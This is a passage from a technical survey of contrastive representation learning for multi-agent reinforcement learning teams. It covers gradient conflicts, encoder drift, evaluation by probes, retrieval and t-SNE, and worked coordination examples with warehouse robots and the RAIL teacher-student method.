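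Conflict between gradients can be measured. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) fine-tunes a robot's control network with an auxiliary loss that directs its attention to the relevant parts of an image. Where the auxiliary gradient $g_{\text{aux}}$ points against the gradient of the action loss $g_{\text{act}}$, the method removes the conflicting component:

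$$g'_{\text{aux}} = g_{\text{aux}} - \frac{g_{\text{aux}} \cdot g_{\text{act}}}{\lVert g_{\text{act}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{act}} .$$

For example, if $g_{\text{act}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{aux}} = (-0.5, 1)$, the correction changes $g_{\text{aux}}$ to $(0, 1)$. The correction was necessary in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps (56%), and without it the total loss eventually spiked. That network trains on an action loss instead of reward, but the same check would work on a robot team's encoder.

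*Wiring Matters* (2026) describes a more drastic failure, in which robot policies stopped following written instructions when an auxiliary loss trained the main network. A stop-gradient avoids this, but the auxiliary task can then influence actions only through an added connection. Starting that connection's weights at zero, the usual precaution, could fail without any visible sign. COLA has the same weak point. Its code reaches the policy only as an extra input, so a policy that ignores this input gains nothing from the consensus.

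Results in reinforcement learning itself are mixed. In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) trained agents jointly on reward and a range of self-supervised losses. They found no meaningful gain over image augmentation alone, even after an automated search for the best combination of losses. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that an auxiliary prediction loss was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. The paper conjectures that the loss helps the network retain information when the reward is uninformative, but interferes with learning when the reward is already informative.

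*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) added an auxiliary loss meant to help an agent learn from the experts around it in a multi-agent game modelled on Minecraft. The agent reached 15.44 ± 1.35 achievements per episode with the loss and 14.44 ± 1.37 without it. An agent that could not see the experts also reached 15.44, so the loss made no clear difference.

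Reward gradients can also keep an encoder from collapsing. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) trained an encoder on images of zero to eight objects, where each action added or removed one. An encoder that learned only to predict its own next representation collapsed, giving every image nearly the same encoding. When it also had to predict a reward, which was 1 for one particular count and 0 otherwise, it formed nine clusters, one for each count. Images with different counts can have the same reward now but different rewards after the same actions, so the encoder has to keep them apart. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) similarly prevents collapse by training the encoder with the loss for imitating actions. A multi-agent method without negatives might benefit in the same way.

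Whether to block reward gradients therefore depends on who uses the encoding. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) trains a policy on a teacher's encodings and then runs it on a student's. It blocks reward gradients because the encoder would otherwise learn to include the teacher's private information, which raises the teacher's reward but is unavailable to the student. In the warehouse, reward gradients would likewise push robot 1's encoding to include its battery level, which would help robot 1 act but make the encoding less like robot 2's.

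If only robot 1 uses its encoding, blocking the reward gradients has a drawback and no such benefit. *CURL* (2020), which presents a method for single agents that learn from images, tested stopping these gradients before the convolutional layers. The resulting representation was good enough for many tasks but clearly worse on a simulated cheetah task.

### Replacing the observation or adding to it

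COLA and CACL give the policy the shared information alongside the agent's own observation, so the policy still has any information that alignment discards. But the policy can learn to rely mostly on one of the two inputs.

RAIL replaces the observation because a policy that also received the teacher's raw observation would learn to depend on it, and the student could not run that policy. TACTIC, by Yu and colleagues, also replaces the observation, but adds reconstruction and prediction losses to keep the information an agent needs.

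Replacing the observation with a latent state is also natural when the observation is an image, because the policy needs a compact encoding anyway. In *Acting Beyond Learning*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give each agent an encoder that combines its current image with its history into a local latent state, which the policy acts on. During training, another network infers a global state from all the local ones, and the contrastive loss applies to this global state. No loss term forces two agents' local states to match, so each can keep information specific to its agent.

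In a game where five agents push a ball across the screen, Yang and colleagues' agents needed 31.0 ± 4.5 steps, compared with 49.3 ± 21.0 for the best baseline. Replacing the contrastive term with an image reconstruction term lowered performance in the six-agent version. This fits the suggestion in the previous section that contrastive learning works better than reconstruction on images.

A designer can also pass the encoder's output through an additional projection network before applying the contrastive loss, as in *Oracle-Guided Masked Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Visuomotor Policies* (2025). A policy that reads the output before the projection may keep details that the loss would otherwise remove.

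### Drift

Even when the two losses are kept apart, the policy's inputs change as the encoder trains. Suppose the encoder represents an open door as (1, 0) and a closed one as (0, 1), and the policy has learned to turn the robot back at (0, 1). If training rotates the whole space by a quarter turn, the open door becomes (0, 1) and the closed one (−1, 0). The rotation preserves the similarity between any two encodings, so the contrastive loss does not change, but the robot now turns back at open doors. Real updates are small, so the policy can usually adapt, but it uses up experience relearning the same behaviour. Mammadov and colleagues note that contrastive representations can keep drifting after alignment seems to have levelled off.

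The same drift can happen in the multi-agent methods. In COLA, swapping the meanings of codes 2 and 3 throughout the system leaves the loss unchanged. In CACL, swapping the first and third numbers in every robot's messages also leaves it unchanged. But each CACL robot trains against stored messages from its teammates, so a robot that made the swap alone would raise its own loss. This probably slows the drift.

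The policy also changes the data the encoder trains on. Robots that act at random early in training often end up in front of closed doors, while trained robots plan around the doors. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) describes how, in a single agent, such shifts cause representations to drift, some units to stop responding, and the network to lose capacity to learn. In a team, the data also changes as each teammate learns.

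COLA's teacher and SCALE-COMM's target encoder are slow-moving averages of the network in training, which steadies the training target. At each update, COLA's teacher gives its old weights 99.6% of the average. However, COLA's policy reads the student's code, which can still change quickly. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) instead gives the policy and value function a fixed copy of the encoder and refreshes it every 250 steps. The inputs stay stable between refreshes and shift all at once when the copy changes.

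Another option is to describe each observation by its similarity to a set of reference observations, called anchors. In the example above, an open door would still have the same encoding as the "open" anchor after the rotation, if the anchors rotate too. But anchor encodings shift with every encoder update, so *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) uses a running average of them that keeps 99.9% of the old value at each step.

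Some methods add a loss term to stabilize the encoder. In *VIGOR* (2026), one encoder feeds a model of the environment, the value networks and a planner. A loss that makes predictions consistent across altered images can distort this encoder, and the errors spread as the planner predicts several steps ahead. *VIGOR* therefore adds a term that keeps the encoding of a strongly altered image close to that of a mildly altered one. RAIL uses a stability loss that discourages encoder updates from changing the policy's outputs.

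SCALE-COMM stores recent encodings in a queue and uses them as negatives. A queue of 4,096 entries could raise the maximum mutual information that InfoNCE can certify to 12 bits, compared with 6 for a batch of 64, with little extra computation. The queue also keeps some data from earlier policies among the negatives. But old entries come from an older version of the encoder, so the loss may separate them from new encodings just because of their age. Storing outputs from the slowly updated copy of the encoder would reduce this problem, though the published training procedure stores outputs from the fast encoder.

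### Timing, weights and cost

Training can alternate between the two losses. For each batch of stored episodes, COLA updates the student first and then the reinforcement learning networks. RAIL updates the encoders several times with the policy frozen, and then the policy with the encoders frozen. In both methods, each loss trains its own weights. Lin and colleagues also tried alternating, but it failed, which suggests that alternating is not enough by itself, because the reward could still change the messages that agents sent.

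Abouelyazid and Hammad describe SCALE-COMM's training schedule in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Their formula multiplies the self-supervised losses by a weight $\lambda(t)$ that rises during training, so that these losses don't interfere with policy learning early on. Their training procedure instead begins with self-supervised pre-training on data from a hand-written policy. It then trains the policy by reward and keeps only one of the self-supervised losses, temporal prediction, so the contrastive losses matter most at the start.

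Without the schedule, the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier trained on the frozen encodings, fell from 99.5% to 92.7%. Abouelyazid and Hammad do not report how many deliveries the robots made without the schedule, so the evidence for it is limited to the representations.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) uses the opposite schedule. Its auxiliary loss, which trains a language model to predict its next observation, has the weight

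$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\bar R}{R_{\max}}\right),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average return of a group of attempts and $R_{\max}$ the highest possible return. Groups that earn 20% of the maximum get a weight of 0.8, and groups that earn 90% get 0.1. The reasoning is that an agent that rarely succeeds learns little from reward and needs another signal. This seems more suitable for a game like Find-Goal, where early rewards are rare, while a rising weight makes sense if the reward is informative from the beginning. The right weight can also be very small. In *EchoRL* (2026), which trains language models, an auxiliary weight of 0.1 noticeably reduced final performance, and later tests used 0.001.

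Pre-training the encoder and then freezing it, as in TACTIC, prevents encoder drift. However, the trained team may reach situations that the pre-training data did not contain, and a frozen encoder cannot adapt to them. SCALE-COMM allows either freezing the encoder or training it further.

SCALE-COMM uses 82% more processor time and takes 77% longer to run than the simpler self-supervised methods. Abouelyazid and Hammad attribute this to the comparisons across agents and the prototype updates. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size.

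In a simulated warehouse, three robots using SCALE-COMM made 37.2 ± 1.8 deliveries per episode, compared with 35.3 ± 2.6 for the best of the simpler methods. The gain of 1.9 deliveries, or about 5%, is about as large as the spread of the results. All methods trained the policy with the same settings, so it is unclear whether a simpler method would have caught up with 77% more training time.

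## Measuring what the shared representation contains

A count of deliveries measures what a team achieves, not what its robots' encodings contain. Researchers examine the encodings using message symmetry, retrieval of the matching item, probes and cluster plots. Each method can make a poor representation look good.

Suppose robots 1 and 2 both see the door, which is open half the time, and a step counter that runs from 1 to 100. The table gives scores for four possible encoders. Symmetry is the similarity between the two robots' encodings of the same observation. Retrieval is how often robot 1's encoding picks out robot 2's encoding from the same moment among 64 candidates drawn from many shifts, with ties broken at random. The door probe predicts from the frozen encoding whether the door is open.

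| What the encoding represents | Symmetry | Retrieval | Door probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a constant) | 1 | 2% | 50% |
| The step counter | 1 | 74% | 50% |
| The door | 1 | 3% | 100% |
| The door, in a different code for each robot | Low | About 2% | 100%, with one probe per robot |

The step counter scores much higher on retrieval than the encoding of the door, although it contains no information about the door. The door encoding scores poorly because about half of the candidates have the same encoding.

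### Message symmetry

Lo and colleagues measure whether CACL's agents use the same messages for the same observations. They feed one agent's observations to every agent and compare the resulting messages. If $m_i(o)$ is the message that agent $i$ would send on observing $o$, the symmetry of $n$ agents over $T$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos\big(m_i(o_{j,t}),\, m_j(o_{j,t})\big).$$

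CACL had the highest symmetry in all three games.

| Game | DIAL | Positive listening | AEComm | CACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Find-Goal | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Traffic-Junction | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a chance level. Because the values in a message are never negative, even unrelated messages tend to have a fairly high cosine similarity. Two messages drawn uniformly at random have an average similarity of a little over 0.75, so AEComm's 0.80 in Traffic-Junction is close to chance. The chance level is lower if a method's messages mostly consist of values near 0 or 1, so each method needs its own. The average similarity between a method's messages about different observations would provide it. Subtracting that average would also give a score of zero to a method that always sends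 the same message, which otherwise gets a perfect score.

Lo and colleagues also showed that CACL's messages are not constant. In Find-Goal, they compared messages sent when the goal was at position (1, 1) with messages sent when it was at (5, 5), (9, 9) or (13, 13). The similarity of CACL's messages fell steadily as the distance between the goal positions grew, while AEComm's showed no such trend.

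The formula gives both agents the same view, so symmetry is also weak evidence that agents with different views of one state send similar messages, as the contrastive loss trains them to do. A team whose members share one encoder, like SCALE-COMM's, scores exactly 1 before any training. The formula also covers only sending. *Emergent Language*, a 2024 survey of the languages that agents develop, calls a code asymmetric if an agent uses it differently as a sender and as a receiver. A CACL agent's sending and receiving could well differ, because they are trained with different losses.

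A code that works within one team may not work with agents from another. Lo and colleagues tested this by forming mixed teams of agents trained in separate runs. In Find-Goal, mixed CACL teams needed 469 ± 15 steps of a possible 512, and the other methods' mixed teams needed between 476 and 492. The best result was 440 steps, by teams that combined AEComm agents with positive-listening agents, so sharing a training method was no great advantage. In Predator-Prey, mixed CACL teams earned −17.2 ± 5.1, better than AEComm's −37.9 ± 7.2 but still a net penalty. CACL's loss does not make separate runs use the same order for the four numbers in a message.

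### Retrieving the matching item

Abouelyazid and Hammad compared SCALE-COMM's encoder with three general-purpose self-supervised methods on 40 recorded warehouse episodes of 200 steps each. SimCLR is the image method from the first section. MoCo adds a slowly updated encoder and a queue of negatives, and SwAV assigns inputs to learned prototypes. SCALE-COMM retrieved the matching item in 98.4% of cases, compared with 66.3% for SimCLR, 67.8% for MoCo and 68.8% for SwAV.

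InfoNCE trains the encoder on nearly the same task as retrieval, so a high retrieval score mainly confirms that training worked. When Abouelyazid and Hammad removed the contrastive alignment, the score fell to 71.2%, close to the three baselines. The score also depends on the number and difficulty of the candidates. An encoder that represents only the step counter finds the right partner 74% of the time among 64 candidates but only 10% among 1,000. Abouelyazid and Hammad do not report how many candidates they used.

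Several of the other measures also favour SCALE-COMM by design. One measures how well the learned prototypes agree with the true task categories, on a scale from 0 to 1. SCALE-COMM scored 0.87, SwAV 0.39, and the two methods without prototypes almost zero. Another compares the geometry of the encodings with that of the messages. SCALE-COMM scored 0.999, but one of its training losses maximises this kind of similarity. On a measure of consistency between adjacent time steps, all four methods scored between 0.040 and 0.046, even though temporal prediction has the second-largest weight in SCALE-COMM's loss.

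### Probes

A probe tests whether messages contain a particular piece of information. Lo and colleagues probed messages from 30 episodes of Find-Goal. One probe predicted whether the sender could see the goal. The other used only messages from agents that could see the goal, and predicted which of five regions of the grid the goal was in, with a chance accuracy of 20%. The probes had two layers, like the network agents use to read each other's messages. Lo and colleagues then repeated the test with one-layer probes.

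| Probe | DIAL | Positive listening | AEComm | CACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal location, two layers | 68.2% | 78.3% | 76.1% | 91.3% |
| Goal location, one layer | 52.3% | 53.7% | 48.2% | 79.2% |
| Goal visibility, one layer | 94.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 87.7% |

All methods did about equally well on visibility with two layers, but CACL fell below the other three with one. This fits the contrastive objective, because the goal's location is a property of the state, whereas its visibility depends on the agent. CACL pulls the message of an agent that sees the goal towards the simultaneous messages of teammates that don't, which should blur the distinction between them.

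The difference between the two probes means that CACL's messages contain the sender's view of the goal, but not in a form that a single layer can read well. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates whether information is present from whether it can be decoded linearly, and reports that non-linear probes sometimes recover structure that linear ones miss. The two-layer probe is the better guide here because it resembles the receiver's own network. But it learns from thousands of correct labels, while a receiving agent learns only from the reward. The survey describes a measure that partly addresses this problem by also counting the effort a probe needs, such as the amount of training data.

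The location result may also be too high. Lo and colleagues split the messages at random, using 70% to train the probe and 30% to test it. If they split individual messages instead of whole episodes, many test messages came from episodes that were also in the training set. The goal presumably stays in one place throughout an episode, so a probe that can identify the episode can also give the goal's location. This would inflate CACL's result most, because its loss groups messages by episode.

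One check is to assign each episode a random region and retrain the probe. Accuracy well above 20% on these labels would show that the probe recognises episodes. Message similarity falls steadily with the goal's distance, which suggests that CACL's advantage is at least partly real, since recognising episodes would not make messages about nearby goals more alike.

Even a clean probe result may reflect a correlation. For example, a probe for battery level may rely on the door. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot control models, therefore distinguishes three levels of evidence. Weak decodability means a linear probe works on new data similar to its training data. Strong decodability means the same probe still works, without retraining, after someone changes the inputs that determine the answer. Steerability means the model uses the signal to make decisions.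 To test robot 3's messages for strong decodability, a designer could move the blockage to another aisle in the simulator, leave everything else the same, and check whether the old probe predicts the new aisle.

### Cluster plots

Cluster plots don't require researchers to choose a question in advance. Lo and colleagues compressed the messages from ten Find-Goal episodes to two dimensions with t-SNE, which tends to keep similar points close together, and then grouped the points with a clustering algorithm. One cluster contained messages from agents that saw the goal, another from agents that saw a teammate, and two more from agents that saw neither. Messages in the same cluster could come from different agents and episodes, which supports the claim that the agents share a code.

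The gaps between the clusters are weaker evidence. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any well-clustered t-SNE plot could have come from strongly separated data or from data with arbitrarily weak separation. In one of its examples, the plot shows two clear clusters although all the original points are almost equally far apart. In another, a third of the original points are outliers, but the plot places them inside two clusters. Moving a single data point can also destroy the clusters in a plot. A clustering algorithm run on the plot, as in Lo and colleagues' analysis, inherits these errors.

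CACL's messages have only four numbers, so the algorithm could have grouped them directly. That would remove the distortion, but researchers would still look for a meaning after seeing the groups, and with four groups it is easy to find one. Xu and colleagues' plot of the stages of a StarCraft battle, coloured by COLA's codes, has the same weakness.

### Whether anyone uses the message

All these measures cover what a message contains, not whether a teammate acts on it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does.

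Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple matrix games, in which each agent picks an action and a table gives the rewards. In some cases, an agent's messages revealed its next action, but the other agent's behaviour did not depend on them. The informative messages were a by-product of the task and the network's architecture. The same could easily happen with contrastive training, because CACL's loss makes messages informative whether or not other agents use them.

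To detect listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication. For each of $T$ test games, it considers every message $m$ that agent 2 might send and computes how agent 1 would respond:

$$\mathrm{CIC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{games}}\;\sum_{m,a} p(a,m)\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}, \qquad p(a,m) = \pi_1(a \mid o_1, m)\,\pi_2(m \mid o_2).$$

Suppose robot 3 is equally likely to send "blocked" or "clear", and robot 1 turns back 90% of the time after "blocked" and 10% of the time after "clear". The influence is then 0.53 bits. If robot 1 turns back half the time after either message, the influence is zero, no matter how accurate robot 3's reports are.

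The formula has to be applied to each game separately. An older measure pools all games before comparing one agent's messages with the other's actions. Lowe and colleagues give an example in which rewards change randomly from game to game, agent 1 always announces its action truthfully, and agent 2 always picks the best response. Agent 2 relies on every message, but over many games each announcement precedes each response equally often, so the pooled measure is zero.

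CIC cannot be applied to CACL unchanged. A CACL agent can send only one message for a given observation, so CIC is zero even if teammates rely on that message. A test would have to replace the message with ones recorded at other moments and check whether the receiver acts differently. Yoshida and Taniguchi did something similar when they replaced their agents' messages with random values or zeros.

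### Do better scores mean more reward?

Abouelyazid and Hammad's warehouse experiment allows a comparison of representation scores with team results. The table combines the two for the four encoders.

| Method | Retrieval | Probe accuracy | Deliveries per episode | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.663 | 0.894 | 35.3 ± 2.6 | 44.5% |
| MoCo | 0.678 | 0.905 | 35.1 ± 2.8 | 43.6% |
| SwAV | 0.688 | 0.377 | 35.2 ± 2.0 | 45.6% |
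| SCALE-COMM | 0.984 | 0.995 | 37.2 ± 1.8 | 42.0% |

SwAV's probe accuracy was less than half of MoCo's, but the robots made almost the same number of deliveries with either. SCALE-COMM led on every measure, but its 30-point lead in retrieval came with only the small gain in deliveries described earlier. Across the four methods, the rank correlation with deliveries is 0.4 for both retrieval and probe accuracy. Random rankings of four methods would produce a correlation at least that high 9 times out of 24, so the experiment can't establish a link in either direction.

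The architecture plausibly explains SwAV's result. The policy also receives a summary of the open tasks, so it can learn about them even if the encoding describes them badly. SwAV's encoder may also have stored the information in a form that a policy network can decode but a linear probe cannot. Removing SCALE-COMM's prototypes lowered probe accuracy from 0.995 to 0.884, but the effect on deliveries is unknown, as is the effect of the training schedule on deliveries.

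The world model LeWorldModel is another case of good probe scores without good control. It matched or beat a rival model, PLDM, on probes but was worse at planning a route between two simulated rooms. Its developers suggested that the problem was in its predictions or the planning procedure, not in the representation. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction, found that a linear probe recovered the agent's position with a correlation above 0.997 in both versions tested.

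The best evidence for probes comes from single-agent reinforcement learning. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) pre-trained encoders with many self-supervised methods on recordings of nine Atari games. They trained linear probes on the encoders to predict whether a state yields a reward and which action an expert would take, then trained agents on the same encoders. Probe scores correlated strongly with the agents' game scores, and the correlation was statistically significant for the reward probe (p < 0.001). The probes needed up to 600 times less computation than full reinforcement learning.

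Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies probed for facts about the state, such as the positions of objects, without showing any link to performance. Their own targets include the expert's action, and a probe for that action needs whatever information the right decision requires. In the warehouse, an encoding that drops robot 1's battery level could pass a probe for the door and still fail a probe for whether a skilled robot would go and recharge.

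A probe score is a reasonable substitute for team reward only if someone has checked, on similar tasks and with enough methods, that the two are positively correlated. Zhang and colleagues checked this for single agents that see the screen of an Atari game. A comparison of four methods in one warehouse environment is too small to check it for teams.

### Teammates' views in Counter-Strike 2

X-Ego measures sharing in much richer observations, the first-person video clips described in the section on pairs. Its method is cross-ego contrastive learning (CECL). The dataset contains about 124 hours of synchronised video from 372 players, covering 1,011 rounds in 45 matches.

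The researchers tested whether one player's clip reveals where the other players are by training a classifier to predict which of the map's 23 named places the player's teammates occupy, or which the opponents occupy. They masked the mini-map in the corner of the screen because it would have shown these locations. They also assigned whole rounds to either training or testing, which prevents the leak that may affect CACL's location probe.

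CECL processed the clips with four existing encoders, keeping their weights frozen. It trained a two-layer network on top of them, using the contrastive loss and the location-prediction loss. The main results, from October 2025, include the share of cases in which the predicted set of places was exactly right.

| Video encoder | Teammates, baseline | Teammates, CECL | Opponents, baseline | Opponents, CECL |
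|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 16.9% | 18.1% | 13.5% | 14.6% |
| ViViT | 17.0% | 18.1% | 14.2% | 12.9% |
| VideoMAE | 12.9% | 14.3% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| SigLIP | 17.7% | 17.9% | 11.0% | 13.5% |

The researchers report a mean gain of 1.45 percentage points. They use three measures, including two F1 scores, which balance missed places against false alarms. Across all three, the gains alone average about 1.5 points, but the average change including the losses is only about 0.8 points. Five of the 24 changes were losses, the largest a drop of 3.9 points in one of SigLIP's F1 scores for teammates.

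Even the smaller average may overstate CECL's benefit. The published baseline is a linear probe on the frozen encodings, so some of the gain may come from CECL's extra trained layers. The results also seem to vary between runs. With DINOv2 and apparently the same settings, CECL predicted teammates' places correctly in 18.1% of cases in the main test and 17.0% in an ablation. For opponents' places, the figures were 14.6% and 12.4%. These differences are about as large as the gains. A larger encoder, V-JEPA 2, did not consistently improve with CECL, perhaps because it already captured most of what alignment could add.

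The gain also depended on how many players' clips the classifier received. It was substantial with one or two, shrank with more, and became a slight loss with all five. As the researchers explain, a classifier that has every view no longer needs to infer what teammates see, so any detail that alignment has removed can only hurt its accuracy. A robot that acts on its own view is like the one-player case, where alignment helped most.

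*Egocentric Team AI* (Hans, Wang and Ustun, 2026) summarises results on a wider set of prediction tasks, most of which were not in the October 2025 experiments. The table shows relative changes in accuracy, averaged over encoders.

| What the task concerns | Average change | Task with the best result | Change on that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole game | +7.38% | Which team wins the round | +23.25% |
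| Teammates | +5.59% | How many are alive | +28.00% |
| Opponents | +4.60% | How many are alive | +21.47% |
| The player whose clip it is | −6.49% | Whether the player makes a kill within 20 seconds | +6.38% |

Alignment improved predictions about everyone except the player whose point of view the video shows, as one would expect from the theorem of Yao and colleagues. These gains are relative, so they are not comparable with the earlier 1.45 points. For example, a 7% relative gain on an accuracy of 15% is about one point. The data must differ too, since the October 2025 experiments used only clips in which all ten players were alive, where counting survivors would be trivial. Hans and colleagues report only these averages and best cases, without the underlying accuracies or any measure of spread.

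None of these predictions is used to control a player. Hans and colleagues propose adding CECL to reinforcement learning agents in VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom, and training them on the contrastive and reinforcement learning losses together. They plan to measure joint survival time and the stability of the team's formation, and to probe the agents' encodings for the state of teammates and opponents. The proposal appeared in May 2026, and no results with a policy seem to have been published by early December.

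## When a shared representation helps a team and when it misleads it

Even a representation that improves predictions can add only so much to a team that exchanges no messages. In COLA, agent $i$ computes its code $c_i = g(h_i)$ from its own history $h_i$ of observations and actions. We can therefore rewrite any policy that reads both the history and the code as one that reads only the history:

$$\pi(a \mid h_i, c_i) = \pi(a \mid h_i, g(h_i)) = \pi'(a \mid h_i).$$

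The code cannot raise the best return a team could achieve, however well it is aligned, because it contains only what the agent has already observed. It does help if the encoder reads a history and the policy reads only the latest observation, but giving the policy a memory would help as much.

Experiments with *SACHI* (2026), a method whose agents pass information to one another over a graph, show how much this limit can hurt performance. In a task where each agent needs a specific piece of information from its partner, QPLEX, a relative of QMIX whose agents don't exchange information, had the worst average score of any method, −65.7 ± 12.4. When a team had to outmanoeuvre a trained opponent, only *SACHI* and one other method scored above 80, and both exchange information.

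If agents don't exchange messages, a shared code can therefore help in only two ways. It can make a good policy easier to learn, or it can help agents settle on the same choice. More training should shrink the first gain, since a team without the code can eventually learn the same policy. The second can last, because a team can get stuck on a poor joint policy that no agent has a reason to change alone.

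### Two robots and two doors

Suppose two robots carry a long beam and must leave through one of two doors. Only one door leads to the loading dock, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The robots choose at the same moment, without communicating. They earn 1 if both pick the right door and 0 if both pick the wrong one. If they pick different doors, the beam jams and they lose 2.

Each robot's code names the right door with probability $q$, and the two robots' errors are independent. If both follow their codes, the average reward is

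$$q^2 - 2 \cdot 2q(1-q) = 5q^2 - 4q .$$

| Accuracy of each code | Both right | Split | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 90.3% | 9.5% | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 81.0% | 18.0% | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 64.0% | 32.0% | 0.00 |

Robots that ignore their codes and always use the left door never split, and they earn 0.5. Following the code is better only if $q$ is above about 0.91.

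Suppose the robots trained in a clean simulator, where $q$ was 0.99, and are then deployed in a dusty building, where it is 0.9. Their policies still treat the code as common to both, so their average reward falls from 0.94 to 0.45, less than they would earn without any code. Neither robot can detect the problem from its own data, because each sees only its own code. If one robot did notice and switched to always choosing the left door, the team would do even worse. Its partner would still choose the right door 90% of the time, but the left door would be right only 50% of the time, so they would split in half of all cases and earn −0.55 on average. The robots have to abandon the code together, which requires the kind of agreement that the code no longer reliably gives them.

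The same reward can be written in terms of the split rate $s$. If each code is right with probability $q$, both are right with probability $q - s/2$, so the average reward is

$$q - 2.5\,s ,$$

whether or not the errors are independent. Two codes that are each 90% accurate and always make the same mistakes earn 0.9, twice as much as codes with independent mistakes. At this accuracy, the code beats the fixed door only if the robots split less than 16% of the time.

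Aligning agents' representations can help by making their mistakes coincide. Suppose two robots earn 1 together if both choose correctly, lose 2 if only one does, and earn 0 if neither does. Both can see a sign that is right 80% of the time, and each also has its own sensor, which is right 90% of the time with independent errors. They earn 0.45 on average if both follow their sensors and 0.8 if both follow the sign. A team that learns from reward alone could easily settle on the sensors, because if one robot switches to the sign while its partner still uses its sensor, the average falls to 0.20.

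A one-bit code trained to match across the robots would favour the sign, which always matches, over the sensors, which match only 82% of the time. If both policies learn to follow that code, the team earns 0.8. This doesn't break the limit above, because both robots could already see the sign and the code only makes it easier for them to coordinate on it.

### When the code replaces what only one agent sees

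Suppose instead that only robot 1 can see which door is right, and robot 2 can wait and follow it. If robot 1 acts on its own observation, the team always earns 1.

The robots' first views share no information about the doors, so a perfectly aligned encoding contains none either. If that encoding replaces robot 1's observation, robot 1 has to guess. Robot 2 follows robot 1, and the team earns 0.5. A test of agreement would miss this failure, because the robots' encodings match and the robots always choose the same door.

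The loss tends to grow with team size, because more views have less in common. If robot 1's policy also receives the original observation, as in COLA and CACL, the team can still earn a reward of 1.

### When hiding private information is the aim

RAIL, a teacher-student method by Mammadov and colleagues, is designed to discard private information. It is meant for robots whose teacher learns from convenient data, such as exact object positions, while the student sees only camera images. The student fails to imitate the teacher when the teacher acts on something the student cannot see.

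They model the two observations at each step as $o_T = [c, p_T]$ and $o_S = [c, p_S]$, where $c$ is common to both and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are private. They assume that the private parts are independent of each other once $c$ is known. Separate encoders turn the observations into unit vectors $z^T$ and $z^S$, and one policy network reads $z^T$ in training and $z^S$ afterwards. The encoders minimise the sum of three losses. The first is InfoNCE, and the other two are

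$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} z^T_i \cdot z^S_i , \qquad L_{\text{stab}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(\ell^T_{i,\text{old}}, \ell^T_i\big) + \mathrm{sim}\big(\ell^S_{i,\text{old}}, \ell^S_i\big)\Big].$$

The alignment loss is necessary because InfoNCE only requires the right partner to be more similar than the other candidates, but the policy needs nearly the same input from either encoder. In the stability loss, $\ell$ is the policy's list of raw action scores for an observation, and "old" marks the scores from before the current round of encoder training.

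Mammadov and colleagues built one of their two tests, TunnelVision, to expose the problem. An agent crosses a grid with randomly placed obstacles to reach a fixed goal, and a collision ends the attempt. The teacher sees all eight surrounding cells, while the student sees only the three in front of it and can turn to see others. The fastest teacher never turns, so a student that copies it walks into cells it has not seen.

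With RAIL, the teacher's encoding should leave out the cells that the student cannot currently see. The teacher is still trained to maximize reward, but a policy that uses only this encoding collides unless it turns before it moves, so the teacher learns to turn, which the student can copy. In the other test, CollectHealth, the agent gathers five boxes in a 15 × 15 metre room. The teacher is given the boxes' locations, while the student has a camera with a narrow view.

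The table gives success rates, averaged over at least five seeds. Plain imitation trains the teacher alone. SITT, an earlier method, penalises the teacher for visiting states where the student cannot match its actions.

| Method | TunnelVision, teacher | TunnelVision, student | CollectHealth, teacher | CollectHealth, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| SITT | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
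| RAIL without the alignment loss | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| RAIL without the stability loss | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The ablations suggest that the two added losses have different effects. Without the alignment loss, the teacher still does well but the student does worse than the teacher. Without the stability loss, the student keeps up with the teacher, but both do worse in TunnelVision, presumably because the teacher's policy has to learn from inputs that keep changing.

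Success rates don't measure everything the teacher gives up, because they don't count the extra steps an agent takes when it turns before it moves. Mammadov and colleagues also report no version in which reward gradients reach the encoders, so the table doesn't measure how much blocking those gradients contributed.

In TunnelVision, the policy can also change what the two views share, because turning towards a cell brings that cell into the student's view. A warehouse robot could likewise drive to a spot where it and a teammate can both see the same door.

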